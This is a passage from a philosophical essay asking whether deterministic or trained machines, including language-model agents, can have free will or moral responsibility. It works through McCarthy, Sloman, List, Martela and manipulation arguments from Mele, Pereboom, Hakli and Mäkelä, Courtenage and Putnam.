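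The judges left other kinds of system for later cases. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be described as having "a mind of its own", and he declined to define the legal relationship between computers and the people who control or program them. The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal limited its reasoning to deterministic algorithms, which it defined as always giving the same output for the same input. It treated this as equivalent to saying that the program cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. But a language model with fixed weights that always selects the most probable next word can give the same output for the same input even though nobody wrote its responses. If a court applied the majority's rule to that model, it would look for the person who programmed the response, but no such person would exist.

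### If the machine had learned

Hartree's claim, Adler's claim and the Singapore judges' reason for questioning Boonen all depend on someone having written instructions for the task. Hartree and Adler both said that a learning machine might be different. Lovelace limited the engine to what we know how to order it to do. Her remark applies to a trained machine only in a weaker form, because the people who train it know how to order it to learn but may not know how to do what it has learned. Jefferson could no longer complain that the operator of such a machine had arranged the method in advance, but he could still ask whether it felt anything when it wrote its sonnet, because learning to write one doesn't show that it did.

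Samuel's version holds up better because he had already allowed for rules that change other rules. The developers of a trained model choose the learning procedure and what counts as success, so he could still trace the model's aims to them. He would face the difficulty raised by the sergeant and his own doubts about trained networks.

Dretske's argument depends on how training connects a model's inner states to what it does. Training automatically strengthens a connection when doing so reduces errors, which it often does because the state carries useful information. No engineer needs to know that the state exists. In this respect a trained model resembles the rat more than the thermostat, so it seems to do better on Dretske's own test. An objector could reply that food matters to the rat, whereas the developers decided what would count as an error for the model. But this objection concerns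 who gave the model its goals, and philosophers raise it about people too, in thought experiments where someone else has secretly shaped a person's values.

The complaint that the machine could not have done otherwise does not depend on who wrote the rules. If the circuits allow only one next state, they do so whether a programmer typed in the numbers or training set them.

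## The case that a determined machine can still choose

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) argued that a machine can choose even if its circuits allow only one next state. He looked at how brains and chess programs arrive at their actions. Some deterministic processes work out several possible actions, compare their consequences, and end in the one with the preferred result. McCarthy considered this the most basic part of what people call free will.

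### Two parts of a choice

McCarthy divided the mechanism in two. One part works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the preferred action and carries it out. He wrote this down in situation calculus, a logical notation that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. In simplified form, for an agent in situation *s* with two possible actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂

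Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if the agent did *a* in *s*. The rules for Result cover each action but don't determine which one the agent will take. If we add the rule that the agent does whatever Choose picks, only one action follows. McCarthy's example was "greedy John", who can end up with either two million dollars or one million and prefers to be richer.

Suppose a chess program can use its queen to take a pawn or move the queen to safety. It calculates that if it takes the pawn, the opponent's best reply wins the queen. If it counts a queen as nine points and a pawn as one, the capture scores minus eight. The retreat scores zero, so the program retreats, and it would do so every time it met this position with the same settings. The capture was also a legal move, but the program rejected it because of what would have followed, which McCarthy considers enough for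 a simple kind of free will.

Another program could make all the same moves without choosing. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer can store a move for each one in a table, and the program only has to look it up. McCarthy held that such a program has no free will, and he said the same of chess programs by Ken Thompson that looked up their moves in endings with five or fewer pieces. Whether a machine chooses therefore depends on what happens inside it, and someone who sees only the moves may not be able to tell.

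Almost all animals fail the same test, in McCarthy's opinion. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly reacts directly to what it sees, without comparing catching the fly with leaving it alone. People react this way too, and one purpose of practice is to replace comparison with an automatic response. Blinking when a twig comes near your eye is a reflex, but you exercise free will in McCarthy's sense if you weigh the risk to your eyes before walking through the bushes.

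McCarthy called his opinion of frogs a prejudice and described what would change it. Suppose part of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a particular fly, and responds the same way, but faintly, when the frog sees that fly. If a frog facing two flies showed this faint response to each in turn and then consistently chose by taste, he would give up his view.

McCarthy also proposed an experiment for apes. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and six baffles then deflect the prize either to the ape or to a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could follow the prize's path in its mind. The experimenter would also have to rule out shortcuts, such as looking only at the last baffle.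 Dennett told McCarthy that some recent experiments suggested apes do sometimes compare consequences, and McCarthy agreed that such apes would have free will in his sense.

### What a machine can do but won't

In McCarthy's (2000) sense of "can", the program could have captured the pawn, though an objector will say that it never really could. McCarthy explained this sense with a phrase he credited to the four-year-old Sarah McCarthy, "I can, but I won't." To find out what one part of a deterministic system can do, he imagined disconnecting its output and feeding in arbitrary signals in its place. The part can do whatever some sequence of those signals would bring about.

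His example has three connected devices. The second keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never falls. At the first step the first device sends a 2 and the third sends a 0, so the total goes from 0 to 2 and will never be 1. If the first device had sent a 1, the total would have been 1. So the first device can make the total 1, but won't, while the third device can't, because whatever it sends is added to the first device's 2.

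When McCarthy applied this to people, he found that what a person can do depends on what we treat as free to vary. If we allow any movement of a man's joints, he can jump over a building. If we allow only signals to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If we allow only decisions, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. We could narrow "can" further, until a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy thought this last sense superfluous, but anyone who objects that a determined machine cannot choose relies on it.

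The wider senses of free will matter a lot in practice. McCarthy remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

Incompatibilists will answer that McCarthy has changed the subject. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument* summarises a similar reply to Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman, who had each claimed that AI offered a new understanding of free action that removed the conflict between free action and science. Fisher replied that nothing in AI could make free will possible in a deterministic universe, because science requires necessity while free action requires possibility. McCarthy and Fisher could agree on every fact about the three devices, including that the first device, given its state, had to send a 2, and that sending a 1 would have produced a different total. They disagree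 about which of these facts matters to freedom.

### Sloman's list of designs

Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thought that people should stop asking which systems have free will. He explained why in a post of June 1988, "How to dispose of the free will issue", which went out in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic bulletin on artificial intelligence. Most of the debate assumes a single clear line between systems that choose freely and systems that don't. Someone who designs a robot in detail finds no such line, only a long series of design decisions. For example:

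- The robot may have one motive at a time, or store several and compare them.
- All its motives may come from one top goal, such as winning a game, or it may have independent sources of motivation, such as thirst and curiosity.
- Those sources may stay fixed for life or change with experience.
- The robot may be able to examine and change them itself, or they may change as an uncontrolled side effect of something else, as in addiction.

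Each contrast gives "free" a different meaning, which Sloman writes as free(1), free(2) and so on. A chess program that derives everything from the goal of winning is not free in the second sense. Someone with an addiction may be free in the first three senses but not the fourth. Sloman says there is no answer to whether that person is *really* free, just as there may be none to whether a virus is really alive.

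He did not dispute the everyday use of "free will." "Did you go of your own free will or did she make you go?" is a sensible question about a particular influence. But a judge deciding whether to enforce a contract needs a yes or a no, so she can't just describe the differences. She has to decide which ones matter for her purpose. List does something like this for free will in general.

### Three conditions

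List sets three conditions for free will in the August 2025 version of his paper, forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*. He considers them, perhaps with some fine-tuning, necessary and jointly sufficient for both people and machines.

- **Intentional agency**: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities**: it has different courses of action that it could take.
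- **Causal control**: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A belief here is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how things should become, or a ranking of such outcomes. Neither definition refers to feelings.

List uses Dennett's **intentional stance** to decide whether something is an intentional agent. Taking this stance means predicting or explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as something that has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. You take it towards a taxi driver when you expect him to drive to the address you gave. For Dennett, anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the agency is real, just as a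 driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make her able to.

List argues that anyone who explains an action by an agent's goals assumes that the agent had alternatives. When a passenger asks why a self-driving car went through a junction, he wants to know why it did that instead of stopping, and anyone who answers by citing the car's goals assumes that stopping was an option.

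That doesn't prove that the option was really available. Suppose a diner orders lamb because she prefers it to fish, without knowing that the kitchen has run out of fish. Her preference explains her order even though she couldn't have had the fish, because the explanation only requires that she believed it was available. List therefore needs a separate argument that the alternatives are real, which he provides.

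### What makes the difference

The definition of causal control is more exact. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, are true:

1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

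List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" passes both tests, because without it he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would still have raised his arm if the room had been slightly warmer.

If the exact pattern of activity in his brain at that moment had been absent, his brain would probably have had a very slightly different pattern that also amounted to intending to vote "yes", and his arm would have gone up anyway. The exact pattern therefore fails the first test, even if it was enough to produce the movement. List concludes that physical micro-states are too fine-grained to explain actions in this way.

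The tests also work for machines. Suppose a delivery robot takes the lift to save its battery. If the robot uses the ramp when an engineer removes that goal, but still takes the lift when the engineer changes an unrelated digit in its memory, then the goal controls the route. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a language model was a test of the first kind.

The bending strip in Dretske's thermostat also passes both tests, so passing them is not very impressive unless the state in question is really a belief, a desire or an intention.

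### One agent-level state, two micro-states

McCarthy's "can" rests on the conditional claim that the first device would have changed the total if it had sent something else. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejected this way of defending alternatives as too easy. Someone may have an obsession so deep that she cannot even try to leave the house. Perhaps she would succeed if she tried, but we would hardly say that she can leave. List wanted it to be possible for the agent to do something else, without any "if".

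His argument uses levels of description. We can describe a computer as circuits, as an algorithm or as an agent with goals, and the last description leaves out most of the physical detail. A micro-state is the machine's complete state at the most detailed level. An agent-level state includes only the details needed to explain the machine as an agent.

The delivery robot reaches a junction on its way to room 12. It believes that both corridors are clear and about equally long. This agent-level state is *G*. The robot's memory also holds two distance estimates to many decimal places, and the tiny difference between them determines which way it turns.

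| Micro-state | Agent-level state | Only possible next act |
|---|---|---|
| *m*₁: left estimate very slightly smaller | *G* | A: turn left |
| *m*₂: right estimate very slightly smaller | *G* | B: turn right |

Each micro-state allows only one act, so the robot is deterministic at the lower level. But *m*₁ and *m*₂ both realise *G*, so *G* is compatible with both A and B. If an agent can do whatever its agent-level state allows, the robot can turn either way.

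List stated the general point with a function σ that assigns an agent-level state to every physical state. Here σ(*m*₁) = σ(*m*₂) = *G*. The world is deterministic at a given level if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match afterwards. Two physical histories can differ from the start and still match at the agent level for a while, because σ assigns the same agent-level states to both. When they later lead to different acts, the agent-level history branches, although no physical history does.

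List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, illustrates this with a diagram in which one agent-level starting point has three possible futures, while each physical history never branches. He maintains that neither description is mistaken and that a system can be "both at once", deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. *No Easy Compatibilism* explains why such a result would be welcome. Earlier compatibilists who wanted to keep the ability to do otherwise had to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and many philosophers find either denial too much to accept.

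The argument only works if micro-states that realise the same agent-level state lead to different acts. But if we describe the chess program by the position on the board and the scores it gives to moves, every micro-state that fits the description leads to the same retreat, so the capture isn't possible at the agent level either.

List's habit of ordering a non-alcoholic drink raises the same problem. If his tastes belong to his agent-level state, and every brain state that realises that state leads to the same order, then by his own formal definition he could not have ordered a beer. To avoid this conclusion, he can describe the state more coarsely, leaving out some of what settles the order, or assume that at least one of those brain states leads him to order a beer. List recognised that determinism at the psychological level would be a further challenge, and that new scientific findings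 might force people to give up his view.

### Whether the openness is only ignorance

An objector can say that the robot has no options, because it is already in *m*₁ or *m*₂, and someone who thinks that it could turn either way just doesn't know which state it is in. In the same way, a coin that has landed under a cup has no options, even though people who haven't looked say that it could be heads or tails.

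McCarthy's remarks about chess programs fit this objection well. He imagined superhuman Martians who could compute a program's next move from the state of its electronics. A human player might rule out the disastrous moves and still not know which of two good ones the program would make. McCarthy called the player's view of the program a nondeterministic approximation, so in his example more than one move seems possible because the player's powers are limited.

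The openness List describes does not depend on what anyone knows. A Martian who knew that the robot was in *m*₁ could still see that *m*₂ also realises *G* and leads to a right turn, because this is a fact about how the two levels are related. But a similar fact holds for the coin, since "a coin under a cup" fits both heads and tails. Any vague description leaves something open, so List has to say why the agent-level description should be taken more seriously than the vague description of the coin.

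List would say that talking about goals explains things that the detailed description misses. Two taxi drivers may take different roads to the station on different days in different cars. A Martian who followed every particle could predict that both would arrive, but would not notice that both were trying to get a passenger to the same place. If List is right, people would still have reason to talk about goals even if they had better information.

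I think this answers the charge of ignorance but leaves a worse problem. The robot turns left because one number in its memory is slightly smaller than another, and nothing in its beliefs or goals favours left. At the agent level, the turn might as well have been decided by a coin toss. List makes this same point against libertarians when he says that random events in the brain would not give people control, and that the forks in the road must be ones "amongst which we can choose". He could answer that the robot first forms an intention to turn left, and that this intention makes the difference to what it does. But then nothing at the agent level settles which intention it forms. Agent causationists say that the agent settles it, but List wants an account of free will without any mysterious ingredient.

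Other critics attack the separation between the levels. List had said that critics could refute him by showing that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent level. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, tries to show this with a simple probabilistic model, using assumptions he argues List is committed to. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. The robot example makes this easy to believe, because most people who learned that the robot was in *m*₁ would stop saying that it could turn right. List would have to persuade them that they had switched to the wrong level.

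### Thermostats and chess computers

List argues that we should attribute free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation than not doing so. Without this condition, free will would be everywhere, because we can say that even a thermostat "believes" the room is cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to start the boiler. But an engineer can explain a thermostat completely as a mechanical device, and arguably more simply, so the talk of choice adds nothing.

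List treats the chess computer in the same way. We can describe it as a function that maps each board position to a unique next position, without mentioning choice. So List denies free will to McCarthy's main example. McCarthy looks inside the machine for a comparison of alternatives, while List asks which explanation works better.

The chess case is less clear than the thermostat case. McCarthy pointed out that nobody can store a move for every position once there are more than a few pieces on the board. In practice, stating List's function means saying something like "the move with the highest score", which again involves comparing options. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this way.

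List's standard also becomes vaguer for more complicated machines. He says that if an AI system is so complex that explaining it without agency is infeasible in practice, we could say of it what we say of people. But a Martian could feasibly explain both the machine and us without agency, so the objection about ignorance applies again. His best reply is again that the Martian would miss the pattern in what agents do. It would help to know how large such a pattern has to be, since the thermostat's behaviour also has one.

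### Free will without consciousness or blame

List separates free will from consciousness. Being conscious means having experiences from a first-person point of view, whereas others can in principle investigate all three of his conditions from outside. He sees no contradiction in something that meets all three but feels nothing, or in a passive being that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. People have both capacities, but that doesn't show that either requires the other. Some philosophers think that only conscious beings can have real goals or beliefs, and if they are right, a machine without consciousness fails the first condition.

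List also separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires both free will and a capacity for moral thinking. Great apes plausibly meet the three conditions for free will but largely lack that capacity. McCarthy likewise left praise and blame out of his simple theory, and wrote that he did not know whether all praise or blame of robots was artificial.

### Martela's two cases

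List offers criteria and does not claim that any current system meets them. The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). He considers agents that combine a language model with units for memory, planning and carrying out plans. Such an agent sets its own goals, breaks them into concrete steps and adjusts its tactics in response to feedback. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day uncrewed aircraft.

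He thinks both appear to meet List's three conditions, and that we have to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* quotes him as saying that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

Voyager is the more useful case because it exists and other people can examine it. The fictional drone can illustrate how the conditions apply, but it can't be evidence that any real machine meets them. Even for Voyager, List's standard requires talk of goals to explain its behaviour clearly better than a description of the software would, not just to help us predict it.

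The objection that AI systems act only when prompted is also weaker against an agent that sets its own goals. List has another answer, which is that a system could have free will while working on a task and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal.

List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but objects to its terminology. Martela distinguishes "functional" from "physical" free will and attributes only the functional kind to these agents. List thinks this distinction suggests that the functional kind is second-rate. He holds that there is no physical kind, because free will exists only at the level of agents. The difference matters because an incompatibilist could accept everything Martela says about functional free will and still say that the dispute was about the physical kind.

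### The reply from Tehran

In 2026, two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran published a critique of List, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*. They accept his three conditions as necessary but say these describe only level 1, functional autonomy, which is the ability to pursue goals flexibly without constant intervention. At level 2, strong free will, an agent can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. At level 3, it is sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so it can be morally responsible. The philosophers put every current AI system at level 1 at most.

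The two philosophers worry that companies will use List's conclusion to escape blame. If a sufficiently complex system has free will, its developers can say "the system decided, not us." That danger is real, but List's position gives developers little help, because he denies that free will is enough for responsibility. The worry applies more to Martela, since in Aalto's account of his work, moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent as these systems gain more freedom.

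They also accuse List of treating agent-level descriptions as convenient summaries that cause nothing. This seems to misread him. Causal control is one of his three conditions, and he departed from Dennett because he wanted agency to be real. They may want something stronger, in which values and reasons act downwards on the physical processes beneath them. In that case they should say that List's kind of causation is too weak, rather than that he has none.

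Their proposal depends on the step from level 1 to level 2. They argue that revising goals on the basis of values requires caring about those values, and that caring requires conscious feeling, including emotions such as guilt and pride. Sloman's list makes the first part of this argument easier to judge. An engineer could investigate a system's design to find out whether it can change its ultimate goals and whether it can examine them before it does so. Whether the system feels anything when it does so is a further question. In support of their proposal, they cite experiments in which people attribute free will to robots only if they think the robots are conscious. Those experiments show how people use the words "free will", and List could reply that people may be wrong about what choosing requires.

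### Whether language models have beliefs

A more basic objection is that language models may fail List's first condition. If a model answers the same question differently when the user or the wording changes, it is hard to say what it believes. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and List considers the worry behind the phrase, that a model's outputs may fit its inputs statistically while nothing inside it represents the world.

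Suppose a model that controls a delivery van is given a report that a bridge is closed. When the driver asks, it answers that the bridge is closed, but it then plans a route across it. Attributing to the model a *belief* that the bridge is closed would explain the answer but not the route. The second counterfactual would fail too, because the supposed belief would not lead to the right action in similar circumstances.

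List answers with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2025). Developers train a language model to predict text and do not reward it for having beliefs, but beliefs might help it predict well. Someone planning a route from Prague to Toronto does better with an accurate map of the world, and a model continuing texts about such journeys might also benefit from an internal state that works like such a map. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

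This modest conclusion seems right. We can't tell whether training gave a model beliefs just from knowing that beliefs would be useful to it or that training aimed only at prediction. In the case of the van, researchers would look for one internal state that represents the bridge as closed, change it, and see whether the model's answer to the driver and its route both changed. The result could be mixed, as it was with the Spanish passage, where the same exchange changed the language the model named but not the one it wrote in. A model with mixed results may have something close to a belief for some purposes and not for others. List allows for this when he says that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

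## The case that being designed by someone else removes the freedom

List's three conditions for free will concern how a system works now, not where its goals came from. Someone could accept that an AI agent meets all three and still deny that it is free, because other people gave it its goals. This objection relies on the source condition, which also made the dictated apology seem to be the father's and not the boy's. Philosophers have tested the condition on people, using two stories in which someone else arranges a person's choice.

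### Diana and the zygote

The philosopher Alfred Mele set his story in a deterministic universe, where a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can deduce what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later he weighs up his options, judges that a certain act is best and does it, which brings about the event Diana planned.

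Ernie is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control and deliberates well. Nobody coerces or brainwashes him. If he has values that he could not give up, they play no part in this act, and Diana does nothing further once she has made the zygote. Mele drew an argument from the story, which Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, sets out before criticising it:

1. Ernie does not act freely and bears no moral responsibility for anything he does, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
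2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

To defend (2), Mele imagines a second deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary in the normal way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. He has no control in either universe over what caused the zygote, what the rest of the world was like at the time or what the laws of nature are. It is hard to see how he could be free in only one of them.

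The usual defence of (1) is that Diana causes Ernie's behaviour much as robot designers program their machines' responses to stimuli. That defence assumes that a programmed robot isn't free. So using it to show that Ernie is unfree, and then using Ernie to show that robots are unfree, is circular.

Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is only that earlier causes determined his acts, then only people who are already incompatibilists will accept (1). If it is determinism together with Diana's plan, then (2) is false, because people whom nobody planned differ from Ernie in that respect.

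The remaining possibility is that Diana's plan is enough by itself to remove Ernie's freedom. If so, it should also do this in a universe that isn't deterministic, so Kearns describes one. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie has a small chance of collapsing every few seconds, but he never does, and he performs every act she planned. He may still be unfree because Diana used him as a tool, but nobody used ordinary people in this way, so the argument no longer applies to them.

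An incompatibilist can reply that determinism already threatens freedom without Diana, and that she only makes the threat easier to notice. This may be right, but a compatibilist who is not inclined to accept (1) has no reason to believe it.

Someone who thinks that people are free and machines are not should hope that Mele's argument fails, because if both its premises are true, determinism would make people as unfree as robots. To keep the contrast, they need (1) to be true and (2) to be false, so that having a designer removes a freedom that determinism alone would not remove.

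### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's argument, first published in its full form in 2001, proceeds by smaller steps. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, presents the argument's four cases, in each of which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons and does so.

- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide on murder. Without their intervention he would not have killed her.
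- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not intervene directly when he decides.
- Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously that he often reasons selfishly.
- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, and his selfish reasons lead him to murder.

In all four cases Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have offered as sufficient for freedom. His decision comes from his character, and he acts on a desire that he wants to act on. His reasoning would respond to at least some different reasons; for instance, he might spare White if he expected the police to catch him. He can also grasp moral reasons and control his behaviour accordingly.

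Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible in the later one. If so, Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

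The obvious objection is that other people determine what Plum does in the first three cases, but nobody does in the fourth. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, without a designer. If this machine alters or programs Plum in the same way, he seems no more responsible than before.

Machines fit several of the cases in this series. The researchers who exchanged "repeat" for "switch" inside a language model, which reversed its choice, did something like pressing the button. Developers who train a model and then leave it to work are closer to the neuroscientists who programmed Plum, or to his family, depending on how much the training resembles an upbringing.

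### Engineered values

Most arguments against holding robots responsible rest on the claim that responsibility requires some capacity that robots lack. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, noticed that roboticists always answer that they will build the capacity into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume for the sake of argument that engineers succeed in building all of these capacities. The robot they imagine is conscious, has emotions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities.

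This case relies on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as happily. If she examines her values, she approves of them, as Ann does of hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the relevant facts about their present psychology are the same.

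Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is closer to what happened to Beth than to the way people normally acquire theirs. They do not think learning changes this. A robot needs an aim before it can learn, such as maximising its score on a reward function, which assigns scores to outcomes. Engineers supply this aim, and the robot can't get rid of it. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uncomfortable, reflects on what he has done, gives up nearly all his old commitments and becomes a peace activist.

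They know that genes and upbringing shape people too, and answer that the kind of shaping matters. But the definition they borrow from Mele makes this answer hard to defend, because it counts a value as compelled if the agent can't shed it and did not arrange to have it, even if no other agent put it there. Babies don't choose to dislike pain or to want company, and most adults can't shed either value. Even the soldier's son, who changed course because killing had begun to trouble him, presumably did not choose to be someone it would trouble.

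*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, *The Monist*, 2019) applies the argument to harm done by learning systems. The people who built and used such a system may not have known what it would do or been able to control it, so it may seem that nobody is responsible. Some writers suggest giving the machine part of the responsibility, as a member of a "hybrid" group of people and devices. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either.

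### Companies and machines

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares intelligent machines with companies, which most people are willing to blame although nobody thinks a company has feelings. People create both for a purpose. A company can weigh options, act on its decisions and have a concept of harm written into its policies. If these abilities make a company responsible, it seems they should make a machine responsible too.

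Courtenage thinks the comparison fails because of control, and illustrates this with two people, X and Y. Suppose that X wants Y to hurt a third person and will step in if Y seems about to do anything else. Y can still be responsible if he hurts the victim because he wants to. But suppose X secretly plants the beliefs and desires that lead Y to do it. Then Y acts as he wishes but is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage argues that a machine's design controls it in the same way, since the design determines what the machine will seek and how it will choose. He adds that List's approach cannot detect this control because it relies on observable behaviour, and planted desires look like any others from outside.

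Courtenage makes an exception for companies, although founders design them too. Board members can rewrite a company's policies because of their own beliefs, which nobody designed to suit the company. So the company's will depends partly on theirs. A machine's users and developers are not part of it in the way that board members are part of a company.

Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They say a group acts only through members who keep control of what they do, so in the end the members are responsible. Courtenage's argument works only if the members' freedom becomes the company's own, and it isn't clear why it would. If it doesn't, companies are in the same position as machines.

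Courtenage also considers machines that act partly at random or rewrite their own code. Randomness doesn't help, because the designers decided to use it and to make the machine follow the result. Rewriting code doesn't help either, because the machine would evaluate its old code by standards that came from its original design. But he accepts that a design might be weak enough to leave room for responsibility. His example is a robot instructed only to make people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how from happy people. He doesn't say how weak a design has to be, and admits that the line is unclear. Accepting this possibility makes the difference between people and machines one of degree rather than kind, since parents and teachers also steer children without determining everything they do.

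*Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though the theories differ in how severely they restrict the designer.

### A zygote, a child and a trained model

Whether a trained model is more like Ernie or the soldier's son depends on what its developers intended, how they achieved it, and what the model can do about it. The table follows Kearns's version, in which Diana plans all of Ernie's acts, not just one, so that nobody can say he is free the rest of the time.

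| | Ernie | The soldier's son | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others intended | Diana planned every act of his life | His father wanted him to share a soldier's values | Developers want general traits, such as honesty, and skill at many tasks |
| How exactly they got it | Exactly | For a few years | Roughly; training adjusts the model's weights, and developers have to test it to find out what they have made |
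| What the agent can revise | He can change his mind, but Diana foresaw every change | He gave up nearly all his values | It can criticise its values in what it writes, but it does not normally change its own weights |

The model is much closer to the child in how exactly its behavior was planned. A developer who wants an honest model doesn't plan the particular sentences it will produce, whereas Diana planned everything. But developers control far more than parents do. They choose the network's structure, nearly everything it learns from and what counts as success, and they can run the training again if they dislike the outcome.

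The biggest difference is in whether a change of values lasts. The soldier's son was still a different man the morning after his crisis. A language model may conclude in one conversation that one of its values is mistaken, but begin the next with the same weights as before. Some systems keep notes that carry a conclusion forward, and developers may use a model's criticisms when they train its successor, but someone else then decides what to do with them. This weakens a model's claim to its values, but it results from how developers currently build and run models. They could change that and the model would still have a designer, so the weakness doesn't come from having a designer.

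### People as artefacts

Putnam examined two popular arguments of this kind in 1964. They were about whether a robot could be conscious, but people also use them against the idea that a machine could be free.

The first argument is that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a gramophone plays back music, so when we laugh at its joke we are appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam replied that this describes a robot with a library of ready-made routines. Suppose instead that a robot starts out as helpless as a newborn baby and acquires our culture by growing up among people. If it then invents a joke, the programmer did not write that joke, although he made a system that could produce new ones. He might have no idea what it would come up with, just as a psychologist who knew all the laws of human psychology might be little better than anyone else at predicting what people do.

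The other argument is that a robot has no real character, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam compared this with a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. If the operation leaves him able to learn and develop, and perhaps even to become a criminal again, the surgeon has not made him less than human. Putnam added that a robot with the same psychology as a person could be reprogrammed only to the extent that a person could.

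He also thought both arguments had a deeper fault. They rely on the robot being an artefact whose designer chose its behaviour in advance, and we just happen not to be artefacts of that kind. If we found out that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we say, the arguments would imply that we had never been conscious, which is absurd.

The reply is somewhat weaker when the subject is freedom. Although nobody in pain could discover that she had never felt anything, someone who discovered that a designer like Diana had planned her whole life might well conclude that she had never been free. Mele's premise (1) supports that conclusion. Putnam's point is still a problem for the objector, because it means that our freedom could depend on an event that happened before we were born and made no difference to how we think or act.

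### Accepting that Ernie is free

Some compatibilists accept that Ernie and Plum are free. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) calls this the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known defender, held that how freely someone acts depends on how the person's desires fit together at the time, including whether he wants to have the desire that moves him. On Frankfurt's view, it does not matter where the conditions behind the choice came from.

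This reply sounds wrong to most people in the case of the button, so its defenders try to address that reaction. Michael McKenna goes through Pereboom's series in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum in a deterministic world. He says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to call this Plum unfree. If no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, as Pereboom says, the same person should keep an open mind about the Plum with the button. McKenna also points out that we don't usually excuse what real people do after their values change suddenly without their planning it, as happens to some new parents and religious converts.

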